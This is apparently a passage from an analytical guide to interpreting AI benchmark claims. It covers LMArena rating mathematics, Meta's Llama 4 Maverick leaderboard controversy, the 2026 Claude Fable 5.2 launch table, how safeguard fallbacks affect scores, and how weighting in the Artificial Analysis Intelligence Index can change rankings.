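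*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) adds that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, and argues that the arrangement invalidates the very idea of evaluation. That is too strong as a judgement of the 25% score, because a model that had memorized the solutions would presumably have solved far more than a quarter of the problems. But a developer that has the solutions can also gain an advantage without training on the problems, by trying several harnesses or model versions and keeping whichever scores best. This is harder to rule out than memorization. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did it, but outsiders had no way to check.

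FrontierMath scores from 2024 or 2025 shouldn't be compared with current ones, because Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark in June 2026. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

Meta's case involves LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, which calculates ratings from all its users' votes.

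A plain win rate would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a positive strength π and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The site converts them to a scale like the one used in chess, on which a model's rating R is 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant. The probability then depends only on the difference between two ratings:

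P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and a 17-point lead means winning about 52%. Users would therefore hardly notice a small difference in rating, but it can still determine the top-ranked model, and developers announce that ranking.

Two models can be compared even if users never vote between them directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them. This works only if the models' strengths stay the same across the kinds of questions users ask, and if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance.

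Ratings are also noisy. For a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known precisely, the standard error is about 347/√n points (ignoring ties). With 2,000 votes, that is about 7.8 points.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In its April 2025 launch post, Meta reported an LMArena rating of 1417 for Maverick, enough for second place. Meta stated in the same sentence that the rating came from an "experimental chat version". It hadn't released that version, so customers who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

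Testers soon noticed that the experimental and released versions of Maverick behaved differently. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes with the prompts and answers, which showed that the experimental version's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies and added the released Maverick to the site.

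The released model ranked 32nd, according to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena's style control setting, which adjusts ratings for features such as answer length and formatting, lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth. So either style control misses much of what makes an answer appealing, or the two versions differed in more than style.

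A low rank on LMArena doesn't prove that a model is bad. The Decoder noted that some older models ranked above popular ones from Anthropic, and that many of the differences were marginal. Still, the released Maverick was well below second place on Epoch's index of general ability, where it ranked 15th of 101 models at its release.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, responded to wider complaints about Llama 4 by blaming its uneven quality on early technical problems at the services running the model. He also denied that Meta had trained on test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that." The denial may well be true, but Meta didn't need to train on any test to get the 1417 score, because it only had to submit a version that voters liked.

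In an interview published in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the results were "fudged a little bit", according to Branford and Kraft. He added that Meta's team had used different models for different benchmarks to raise its scores, which fits what LMArena had found. If the team did this on other benchmarks too, Meta's launch table combined the best results of several models, and no single model could match them all. Branford and Kraft call this "admitted manipulation", which is a bit strong because the admission came from one former executive, not from Meta.

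### The best of 27 variants

Meta had also tested many other versions on LMArena before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the Columbia Journalism Review's account of private testing, looked for models competing under code names in votes sampled from January to March 2025. It traced 10 to Google, none to academic groups, and 27 to Meta, all tested in the month before Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate image leaderboard.

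LMArena let developers publish only the score of the variant they released. If Meta's 27 variants were equally good, the expected value of the highest rating, in standard errors above the true level, is

∫ x · 27 φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With 2,000 votes per variant, two standard errors are about 16 points. That would raise the winner's expected share of votes against an equal rival from 50% to just over 52%.

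Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. That 17-point gap is about what chance should produce. The error margins were around 21 points. If those are the usual 95% intervals, each rating had a standard error near 11, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average.

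They also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better on some benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in what voters preferred.

The dispute that followed centres on this distinction between luck and real differences. Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer gains by picking the best of many variants, but their paper reports this gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. A rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation draws ratings from a normal distribution and that the gain depends entirely on the assumed spread. Its own simulation of 50 identical variants found negligible differences.

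The rebuttal is right about identical variants. Picking the best of 10 variants would gain 100 points only if their ratings had a standard deviation of about 65 points, and picking the best of 20 would gain 50 points only if it were about 27. Both are far more than the 8 to 11 points of noise in a typical new rating. But developers have no reason to submit identical variants. If the variants differ, picking the best can raise the rating a lot, and most of that gain is real in the sense that voters do prefer the winner.

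Meta's advantage on LMArena seems to have come mostly from tuning a version of Maverick for voters and then releasing a different one. In the Cohere experiments, a gap of 17 points spanned about five places, and 38 points about ten. If ratings near the top were packed as closely, Maverick's fall from 2nd to 32nd would mean a drop of roughly 100 points. That is several times what Meta could have gained by luck from picking the highest scorer among 27 equally good variants.

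Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of the private variants, so they show only that Meta could have chosen its version by LMArena rating. Cohere also competes with the companies it criticizes, as the paper acknowledges.

Private testing gives developers data as well as scores. When Cohere went from testing one variant to testing three, its share of LMArena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of data. It beat a comparable Meta model on 23.5% of a set of LMArena questions when trained without LMArena data, and on 49.9% when that data made up 70% of the mixture. Its MMLU score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the improvement on LMArena's questions did not carry over to MMLU. The effect is large, though another AI model judged the answers and a leading developer's model might gain less.

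### LMArena's reply and new rules

LMArena first answered that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. This disappointed Willison, since choosing which model to release is how a developer can take advantage of private testing. LMArena's longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, argued that any selection bias vanishes quickly because users keep voting after the release.

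More votes do reduce the error from luck. If the best of 27 equally good variants starts 16 points too high after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 would roughly halve the error, assuming LMArena pools old and new votes. But more votes don't correct for tuning. If Meta's experimental version had stayed on the site for years, users might have kept preferring it, and its rating would still have been a poor guide to the model customers could download.

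LMArena promised to state that every developer may test several variants. If a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena would also mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 fresh votes. A developer with exactly 10 equal variants would avoid the label and could still expect to gain about 12 points by luck. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena for stricter rules that would permanently publish every variant's score and limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time.

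The site also promised to mark retired models clearly. Singh and colleagues had found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to users but officially listed only 47 as retired. Dropping models can distort the ratings of those that remain. In a four-model simulation, the researchers retired one model halfway through and changed the mix of questions at the same time. The final ranking differed from the ranking with all four models still competing, because the retired model's old results came from questions that had become less common.

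LMArena, now called Arena, still ranks models by users' votes. Maverick's rating of 1417 can't be compared with one from late 2026, because only rating differences between models in the same calculation are meaningful, and the models and questions have changed since. On Epoch's index, which doesn't depend on votes, the released Maverick has dropped to 160th of 248 models.

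## Reading the Claude Fable 5.2 launch table row by row

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a table of 14 benchmarks and five models. Like Meta with Llama 4, it included scores from a model that most customers can't use, but it labelled them in the cells. Those labels, and the notes under the table, change what several rows mean.

Fable 5.2 has the top score on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. The rows below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Fable 5.1 is the previous version, Opus 5.5 is Anthropic's cheaper model, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are rivals from OpenAI and Google. Scores are in percent, except for the Elo row.

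| Benchmark | What it tests | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code that project maintainers would accept | 49.1 (Xhigh effort) | 42.8 | 41.1 (medium effort) | 45.5 | 32.4 (Xhigh effort) |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4 | 41.4 | 53.9 | 42.5 | 31.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research in a terminal | 74.6 | 68.1 | 64.8 | 58.7 | 52.6 |
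| CyScenarioBench | Cybersecurity | 76.3 (Mythos 5.2) | 61 (GPT-6 Cyber) | — | 67.6 (without safeguards) | 61.7 (Mythos 5.1) |
| OSWorld 2.1 (offline set, partial) | Operating a computer | 89.3 | 79.5 | 81.5 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| RoboDojo Sim | Simulated robotics | 64.9 | 29.8 | — | 39.4 | 27.6 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, rubric | Knowledge work | 66.1 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.2 | 61.5 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, Elo | Knowledge work | 1785 | 1569 | 1611 | 1800 | 1669 |
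| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 74.2 | 57.2 | — | 67.7 | 65.6 |
| Chartography, no tools | Reading charts | 73.4 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 64.4 | 44.8 |

### Unequal effort

According to the notes, every score is for the model's highest available reasoning effort unless its cell is labeled otherwise. This is a reasonable rule for the whole table, but it doesn't hold for every cell.

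On FrontierCode, Gemini ran at medium effort, which probably makes it look worse than it is. Anthropic's own results give a rough idea of how much. In the blog post *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, Vonk (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 45.3% at High effort and 49.1% at Xhigh, a gain of 3.8 points from one step up. Gemini is 8.0 points behind Fable, so one similar gain would still leave it behind, and two would almost close the gap. Gemini is only 1.7 points behind GPT-6 Astra, so the order of those two in this row means very little.

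Fable's own label in this row, Xhigh, is harder to interpret. Vonk calls it the top setting, but Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, lists a score for Fable 5.1 at a "max" setting in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Either Fable 5.2 could have scored higher than 49.1% at a higher effort setting, or Anthropic found that Xhigh worked best and reported that score.

Fable also ran below its maximum effort setting on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance jobs. It scored 41.3% at High effort, against 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The lower setting more likely reduced Fable's score than raised it, so it is unlikely to explain Fable's lead.

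### Scores from the restricted model

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so Anthropic offers it to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only organizations that pass a verification programme can use it.

In three rows, CyScenarioBench, a second cybersecurity test called CVE Rediscovery, and a protein design test, the score in Fable's column is from Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also removed the safeguards from Opus 5.5 in these rows, so they fairly compare what its models can do. But the scores in Fable's column overstate the performance an ordinary Fable customer will get, perhaps by a lot, because Fable's safeguards pass many questions on these subjects to older Opus models.

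Terminal-Bench-Science is the only benchmark for which Anthropic lists both versions. Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, so the safeguards lowered the score by only 0.7 points. The gap could be larger on a test made up entirely of cybersecurity or biology tasks. The three rows are useful only to security teams with access to Mythos.

Even a team with access has reason to be careful with the CVE Rediscovery row. It shows Mythos 5.2 leading Opus 5.5 by 8.3 points, but Vonk points to a footnote in which Anthropic says that, in the company's own evaluations, the new model is "roughly on par with Opus 5.5" at finding vulnerabilities. Both can be true if finding new flaws is a different skill from rediscovering known ones, but then the row is a poor guide to the skill most security teams want.

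### Different tasks and an in-house test

According to a note, each lab's CyScenarioBench scores are based on unique tasks, so the 15-point gap between Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber could come from the models or from the tasks. A reader can't tell which lab's tasks were easier. The row is still useful for comparing Anthropic's three models, assuming they shared a set of tasks.

For OSWorld, Anthropic used an offline set and added the word "partial", which could mean that it ran only some of the tasks or that it gave credit for half-finished ones. If all five models had the same tasks and scoring, as the row implies, the comparison is fair for tasks of this kind. But the scores can't be compared with those in other tables. GPT-6 Astra has 79.5% here, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives it 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, an earlier version. Comparing Fable's 89.3% with OpenAI's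 number would give a lead of 16.7 points instead of 9.8.

Anthropic ran the robotics test, RoboDojo Sim, internally. (Vonk writes that Anthropic measured all 14 rows itself, but then it would have had little reason to single this one out as internal.) A developer knows how to prompt its own model and has less reason to get the best out of a rival's, so any bias probably favours Fable. Only a very poor setup would explain the whole 35-point lead over GPT-6 Astra, though.

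Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on RoboDojo Sim doesn't appear in an outside test. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Fable 5.2 scores 75 on a robotics benchmark, behind OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 79 and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at 78. OpenAI may have improved its models a great deal in the meantime. The outside test is also easier, since the best models already complete most of its tasks, and that shrinks the differences between them. Even so, RoboDojo Sim isn't enough evidence that Anthropic is far ahead in robotics generally. Fable's improvement on that benchmark from 27.6% to 64.9% between versions is a safer finding, because the same company tested both.

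### Ten empty cells

Gemini has no score in seven of the 14 rows, and GPT-6 Astra has none in three. The notes under the table give no reason. Perhaps Google never published a result, or its model refused the tasks, or Anthropic didn't run them.

Neither rival has a score on CVE Rediscovery, protein design or an agentic search test called WANDR. Fable scores highest on all three, but only against other Anthropic models. Excluding these rows and CyScenarioBench, whose tasks are unmatched, leaves ten rows that compare Fable with at least one rival. Fable beats every rival listed in nine of them, which is still impressive but a smaller claim than 13 out of 14. In three of those nine, the only rival is GPT-6 Astra.

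The missing scores are more misleading when a reader tries to rank the rivals. Fable leads GPT-6 Astra by an average of 12.9 points over the 11 rows where both have scores (using the rubric score for AA-Briefcase). It leads Gemini by an average of 5.3 points over seven rows. From these averages, Gemini looks much closer to Fable than GPT-6 Astra does.

Most of that difference comes from the empty cells. Fable's average lead over GPT-6 Astra is 7.6 points on the seven rows where all three models have scores, and 22.0 points on the four rows where only Gemini's score is missing. Gemini's average looks better because it has no scores on the tests where Fable is furthest ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Gemini might have done much better than GPT-6 Astra on those tests, or just as badly. It beats GPT-6 Astra on four of the seven shared rows, which is close to even.

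### The rows Fable lost

Gemini beats Fable 5.2 by 2.5 points on AutomationBench, and Anthropic published the result. A developer that picked benchmarks purely by result would have left it out, so this row is some evidence that Anthropic didn't choose its benchmarks that way.

It isn't strong evidence, because leaving AutomationBench out would have been conspicuous. The AI company Vellum found the benchmark in Anthropic's table for Fable 5.1 too, and OpenAI had featured it in the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Publishing one narrow defeat also does Anthropic little harm when the same row shows a 20-point gain over the previous version. And readers can't tell from a published loss how Fable did on the benchmarks Anthropic left out.

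AA-Briefcase is more informative because Anthropic printed two scores for it, with a different model ahead on each. Fable leads Opus 5.5 by 4.9 points on the rubric score, which is based on a list of criteria. Opus leads by 15 points, practically a tie, on the Elo score, which comes from comparing pairs of answers, as on LMArena.

The disagreement is much larger for Gemini, which scores slightly higher than Opus on the rubric but 189 Elo points lower. On LMArena's scale, that means Opus should win about 75% of direct comparisons. The rubric scores alone would have led readers to think Gemini and Opus were equally good at knowledge work. Anthropic deserves credit for also printing the Elo scores, on which Fable does not rank first.

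Rows where the scores are close should count for little, whichever model wins them. On Chartography, Fable is 0.9 points ahead of Gemini. By the standard error formula for two separate scores, the benchmark would need about 19,000 questions for that lead to be statistically significant.

### When a safeguard blocks the question

Fable 5.2 may have lost on AutomationBench for another reason. Vellum reports that in the earlier table, Fable 5 scored zero on any AutomationBench task where its safeguards intervened. If Anthropic kept that rule and the safeguards blocked 5% of the tasks, then Fable 5.2 solved 54.1% of the others, slightly more than Gemini's overall score. The 5% is only an illustration, but it shows that counting even a small share of blocked tasks as failures can change which model scores higher.

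Evaluators had to choose such a rule when they tested Claude Fable 5, the first version. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's classifiers (programs that screen each prompt) flagged questions on AI model engineering, cybersecurity, and biology or chemistry, and kept them from reaching Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered these questions. Through the programming interface (API), which most evaluators used, customers got a refusal unless they had switched on a fallback to Opus.

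Claude Code, the Anthropic coding app used to run some of the tests, recorded the switch from Fable to Opus in a separate log rather than in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable with Opus's answers.

Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that flagged queries came up in under 5% of sessions on average. The rate on benchmarks was often higher, because test makers like hard science questions. Three evaluators dealt with it in different ways:

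| Test | Opus 4.8's answers counted | Refusals counted as failures | Tasks Fable 5 did alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | 64.9 | — | — |
| Vals AI, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | — |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | — |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | — | 22.8% |

Artificial Analysis counted every fallback answer, so its results measure Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together. Fable 5 came first in its index, with Opus answering about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions, and the combined score was a record 53%. Opus 4.8 scores a little under half on that exam, so if it did about as well on the refused questions, it supplied roughly four of the 53 points.

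Vals AI, another independent tester, published results under both rules. Its overall index hardly changed, but Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. The difference is about 75 of the 198 questions, which Opus must have answered correctly in Fable's place. The 93.18% is therefore a real score for the product with its fallback on, but a very poor estimate of Fable 5's own science knowledge.

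Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 did alone from those on which Opus took over, sometimes halfway through. On the tasks Fable did alone, it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On the tasks that the safeguards diverted, the pass rate was 17.6%. With everything counted, Fable had 22.0% and GPT-5.5 had 24.0%. The choice of rule doubled OpenAI's lead but didn't change the order. (The article also says that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. With that share, the combined rate should be about 21.0%, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.)

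Which of these rules is right depends on the reader. A customer who uses Claude's apps or turns on the fallback gets the blended performance, while one who calls the API without the fallback gets the refusals. A researcher who wants to know how capable the underlying model is should look at the tasks it did alone. That comparison works only if rivals' scores come from the same tasks, as they did on Agents' Last Exam, because leaving out blocked tasks for only one model changes the test.

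These scores can also go out of date without any new model, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers. It has already updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms.

In most of its apps, Anthropic sends Fable 5.2's flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and biology questions to Opus 5. Anthropic ran the launch tests with safeguards on unless a cell is labelled otherwise, so Fable's 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam may again include refusals or answers from Opus. Anthropic refers readers to the system card, its name for a model card, for how it ran the tests.

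Readers can also check a system card for benchmarks missing from a launch table. Anthropic's card for version 5.1 includes the cybersecurity tests ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, which are all absent from the 5.2 launch table. The omission of ExploitBench has an innocent explanation, since GPT-6 Astra had already scored 100% on it.

### OpenAI's launch eight days later

On 17 November OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra, the model in Anthropic's table, with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a model for the hardest projects. The OpenAI and Anthropic launches share at least two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 and FrontierCode 2.0. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) names others, including Agents' Last Exam, the Vals Science Index, a legal test called Harvey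 LAB-AA, and LifeVal. None of those four is in Anthropic's table.

Even scores on shared benchmarks are hard to compare. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, so comparing it with Fable 5.2's 74.6% requires GPT-6 Astra's score. OpenAI's own figure for that model was 64.6%, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra*, but Anthropic's table lists 68.1%. Adding 9 points to OpenAI's figure puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 73.6%, below Fable, while adding them to Anthropic's puts it at 77.1%, above Fable.

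The error margins are wider than either gap. In the Fable 5.1 table, Vellum gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each score on this benchmark. If each score has a standard error of 4 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 5.7 points. Even Fable 5.2's 6.5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra therefore isn't statistically significant, though its 22-point gain over Fable 5.1 clearly is.

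For FrontierCode, Newsroom America reports only that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra. That helps someone choose between OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show how either compares with Fable's 49.1%.

Agents' Last Exam is the most revealing of the benchmarks that Anthropic left out. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which puts GPT-6 Astra 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra loses all 11 of its rows in Anthropic's table, but it would have roughly tied on this one. OpenAI disclosed that Fable 5.2's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. Excluding such tasks slightly raised Fable 5's score, so the exclusion probably didn't create OpenAI's lead.

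Independent testers who run both models under the same rules provide better comparisons than the two companies' launch results do. Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science, as OpenAI had claimed. It found Fable 5.2 ahead on HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, which fits Anthropic's strong result on the original.

Tests built from professional work don't settle the matter either. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, but judged it bad at software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

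### How to read a launch table

1. Check which model each score belongs to. Cross out any row that used a version you can't get.
2. Cross out comparisons between models that took different tasks. Before borrowing a score from another table, make sure that the benchmark's version, task set and scoring rule match.
3. Look for differences in effort, tools, harness and number of attempts. If a fairer setup could plausibly close the gap, treat the row as undecided.
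4. Find out what happened to refused questions, and prefer the scoring rule that matches how you would use the model.
5. Compare two models only on the rows where both have scores. Don't average over different sets of rows.
6. Ignore leads that are within the noise. If the developer gives no error bars, estimate them from the number of questions.
7. Look at the developer's previous table, its system card and its rivals' launches for benchmarks that are missing. Then look for an independent test of the models you are choosing between.

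## How the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages a fixed set of tests

Readers who want an independent comparison can start with an aggregate index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number using a stated rule. In the simplest kind, an outside body runs every model on the same tests under the same conditions and takes a weighted average of the scores. Artificial Analysis computes its Intelligence Index this way, and VentureBeat reports that developers and corporate buyers watch the rankings closely.

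### The nine tests in version 5

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of the index on 27 October. This version has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for a quarter of the total. The Artificial Analysis methodology page lists the details.

| Test | What it tests | Tasks | Attempts per task | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
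| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long business projects | 91 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code that project maintainers would accept | 132 | 3 | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 | 3 | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research in a terminal | 70 | 3 | 15% | No |
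| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 | 5 | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge, and admitting ignorance | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | No |

Artificial Analysis multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results to get the index. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, gives Mistral Large 4 category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. He warns against rebuilding totals from these category scores, but in this case their average, 26.05, nearly matches the official total of 26.0. A buyer who sees only the total can't tell that the category scores range from 13.0 to 40.6.

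AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result is an Elo rating, not a percentage. Artificial Analysis converts it with

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating in October, 1812, which becomes 0.656, or 65.6 points out of 100. The 2,000 in this formula acts as a second weight. If the company had used 1,000, any gap between two models on this test would count double, as long as neither model hit the limit.

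### What the developer can no longer choose

Artificial Analysis chooses the tests and the conditions, and developers can't leave out a result. It writes or selects the prompts, uses the same harness for every model on a given test, and retries failed calls up to 30 times. Private tests make up 60% of the index's weight, which makes it less likely that models saw the answers in training.

Testing models under "the same conditions" still involves judgement. HLE-Diamond has 272 questions with images, and a model that can't accept images has to answer them from the text alone. If such a model gets 40% of the other questions right and none of these, its HLE-Diamond score falls from 40% to 29%, which lowers its index score by about 1.1 points. That is fair for a customer who needs images, but somewhat harsh for one who works only with text.

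AI models also do much of the grading. Small OpenAI models are the only AI judges on GDP.pdf, FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 45% of the index. They mostly compare an answer with a known solution or a list of criteria, which limits how much they can favour OpenAI's models. Grading AA-Briefcase is more subjective, and for that test Artificial Analysis uses panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

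Readers can use results like these to check a developer's own table. On FrontierCode, Artificial Analysis measured 46% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42% for GPT-6 Astra, within a point of the scores Anthropic published when it launched Fable 5.2. On Terminal-Bench-Science, its score of 59% for Opus again agreed with Anthropic's, but it measured 63% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with Anthropic's 68.1%. So Anthropic doesn't seem to have understated its rival's score, and with 70 tasks, a 5-point gap could be chance.

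The same check doesn't work for AutomationBench. Gemini 4 Argon scores 78% on Artificial Analysis' version, while the best score in Anthropic's table is 53.9%, probably because Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

### How precise the index is

The announcement of version 5 gives no margin of error for the index, but readers can estimate one. If the errors on the tests are independent, the standard error of a weighted average is

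√(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + …)

where w is a test's weight and SE its standard error. Four tests with few tasks contribute most of it. These are rough figures for Opus 5.5, with an assumed score on Terminal-Bench 4.0:

| Test | Tasks | Score | Standard error | Standard error × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 46% | 4.3 | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 60% (assumed) | 6.0 | 0.60 |
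| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 59% | 5.9 | 0.88 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 61% | 7.7 | 0.77 |

Together they give √(0.65² + 0.60² + 0.88² + 0.77²) ≈ 1.5 points. AA-Briefcase would add a little, but its rating needs a different formula. Repeated attempts lower the figure somewhat by averaging out a model's good and bad runs, but they can't remove the luck of which tasks the test contains.

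If two models' scores on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their totals also has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a lead must be roughly 3 points to be statistically significant. In October, Opus 5.5 led with 58, GPT-6 Astra had 57, and GPT-6.1 Sol had 55. The first two were effectively tied, and Sol's 3-point gap behind Opus 5.5 was borderline significant. Gemini 4 Argon, the best model from any other company, was clearly behind at 50.

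Artificial Analysis does publish error margins for a different index, which measures how much accuracy an open model retains when various companies host it. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) reports an average 95% margin of ±4.3 points. On one of the index's three tests, going from 10 attempts per question to 25 narrowed the margin from ±4.7 to ±2.6. The extra attempts alone should have narrowed it to about ±3.0 (4.7 divided by √2.5), so improved grading may explain the rest.

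Reasoning effort changes the score far more than any of this noise does. Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort.

### How a change of weights reverses the order

Artificial Analysis chooses the tests in its index, just as a developer chooses those in a launch table. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing here means raising a score step by step. Artificial Analysis also chooses how to weight the tests, which can determine which of two close models ranks higher.

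The table below compares Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on four of the nine tests. The third column of numbers shows the index's weights for these four tests, scaled up proportionally to add to 100%. The last column shows weights that a software company might prefer.

| Test | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Index's proportions | Software company's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46 | 42 | 30% | 50% |
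| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 59 | 63 | 30% | 20% |
| HLE-Diamond | 68 | 64 | 20% | 20% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61 | 72 | 20% | 10% |

With the index's proportions, Opus averages 0.3 × 46 + 0.3 × 59 + 0.2 × 68 + 0.2 × 61 = 57.3, and GPT-6 Astra averages 58.7. With the software company's weights, Opus has 54.5 and GPT-6 Astra 53.6. (GPT-6 Astra's physics score comes from its high setting and its other scores from the maximum.)

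A smaller change, moving 10 percentage points of weight from physics to coding, would be enough to put Opus just ahead. Opus leads by 4 points on coding and trails by 11 on physics, so each percentage point moved shifts the result by 0.15 points in its favour. Neither set of weights is wrong, because a physics laboratory and a software company need different things from a model.

An index-maker can also change a test's influence without changing its weight. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If Opus and GPT-6 Astra would solve those 30 every time, including them would raise their scores to about 78% and 84%. GPT-6 Astra's lead on physics would shrink from 11 points to about 6, and its lead in the four-test average from 1.4 to about 0.5. Dropping saturated problems is sensible, but it gives physics more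 influence, just as a higher weight would.

### Why varied tests make a ranking less stable

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats combining test results into an index as a voting problem. The tests are the voters, the models are the candidates, and the index is the rule that turns votes into a result.

Voting rules run into trouble when the voters disagree. Suppose three tests rank three models as follows:

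| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | A | B | C |
| Test 2 | B | C | A |
| Test 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A majority vote therefore ranks them in a circle, with no winner.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule gets around this completely. His theorem covers any rule that can turn every possible set of rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking. No such rule can meet three desirable conditions at once. If every test ranks A above B, the overall ranking should too. Whether A ranks above B overall should depend only on how the tests order those two, not on where a third model ranks. And no single test should determine the overall ranking regardless of the others.

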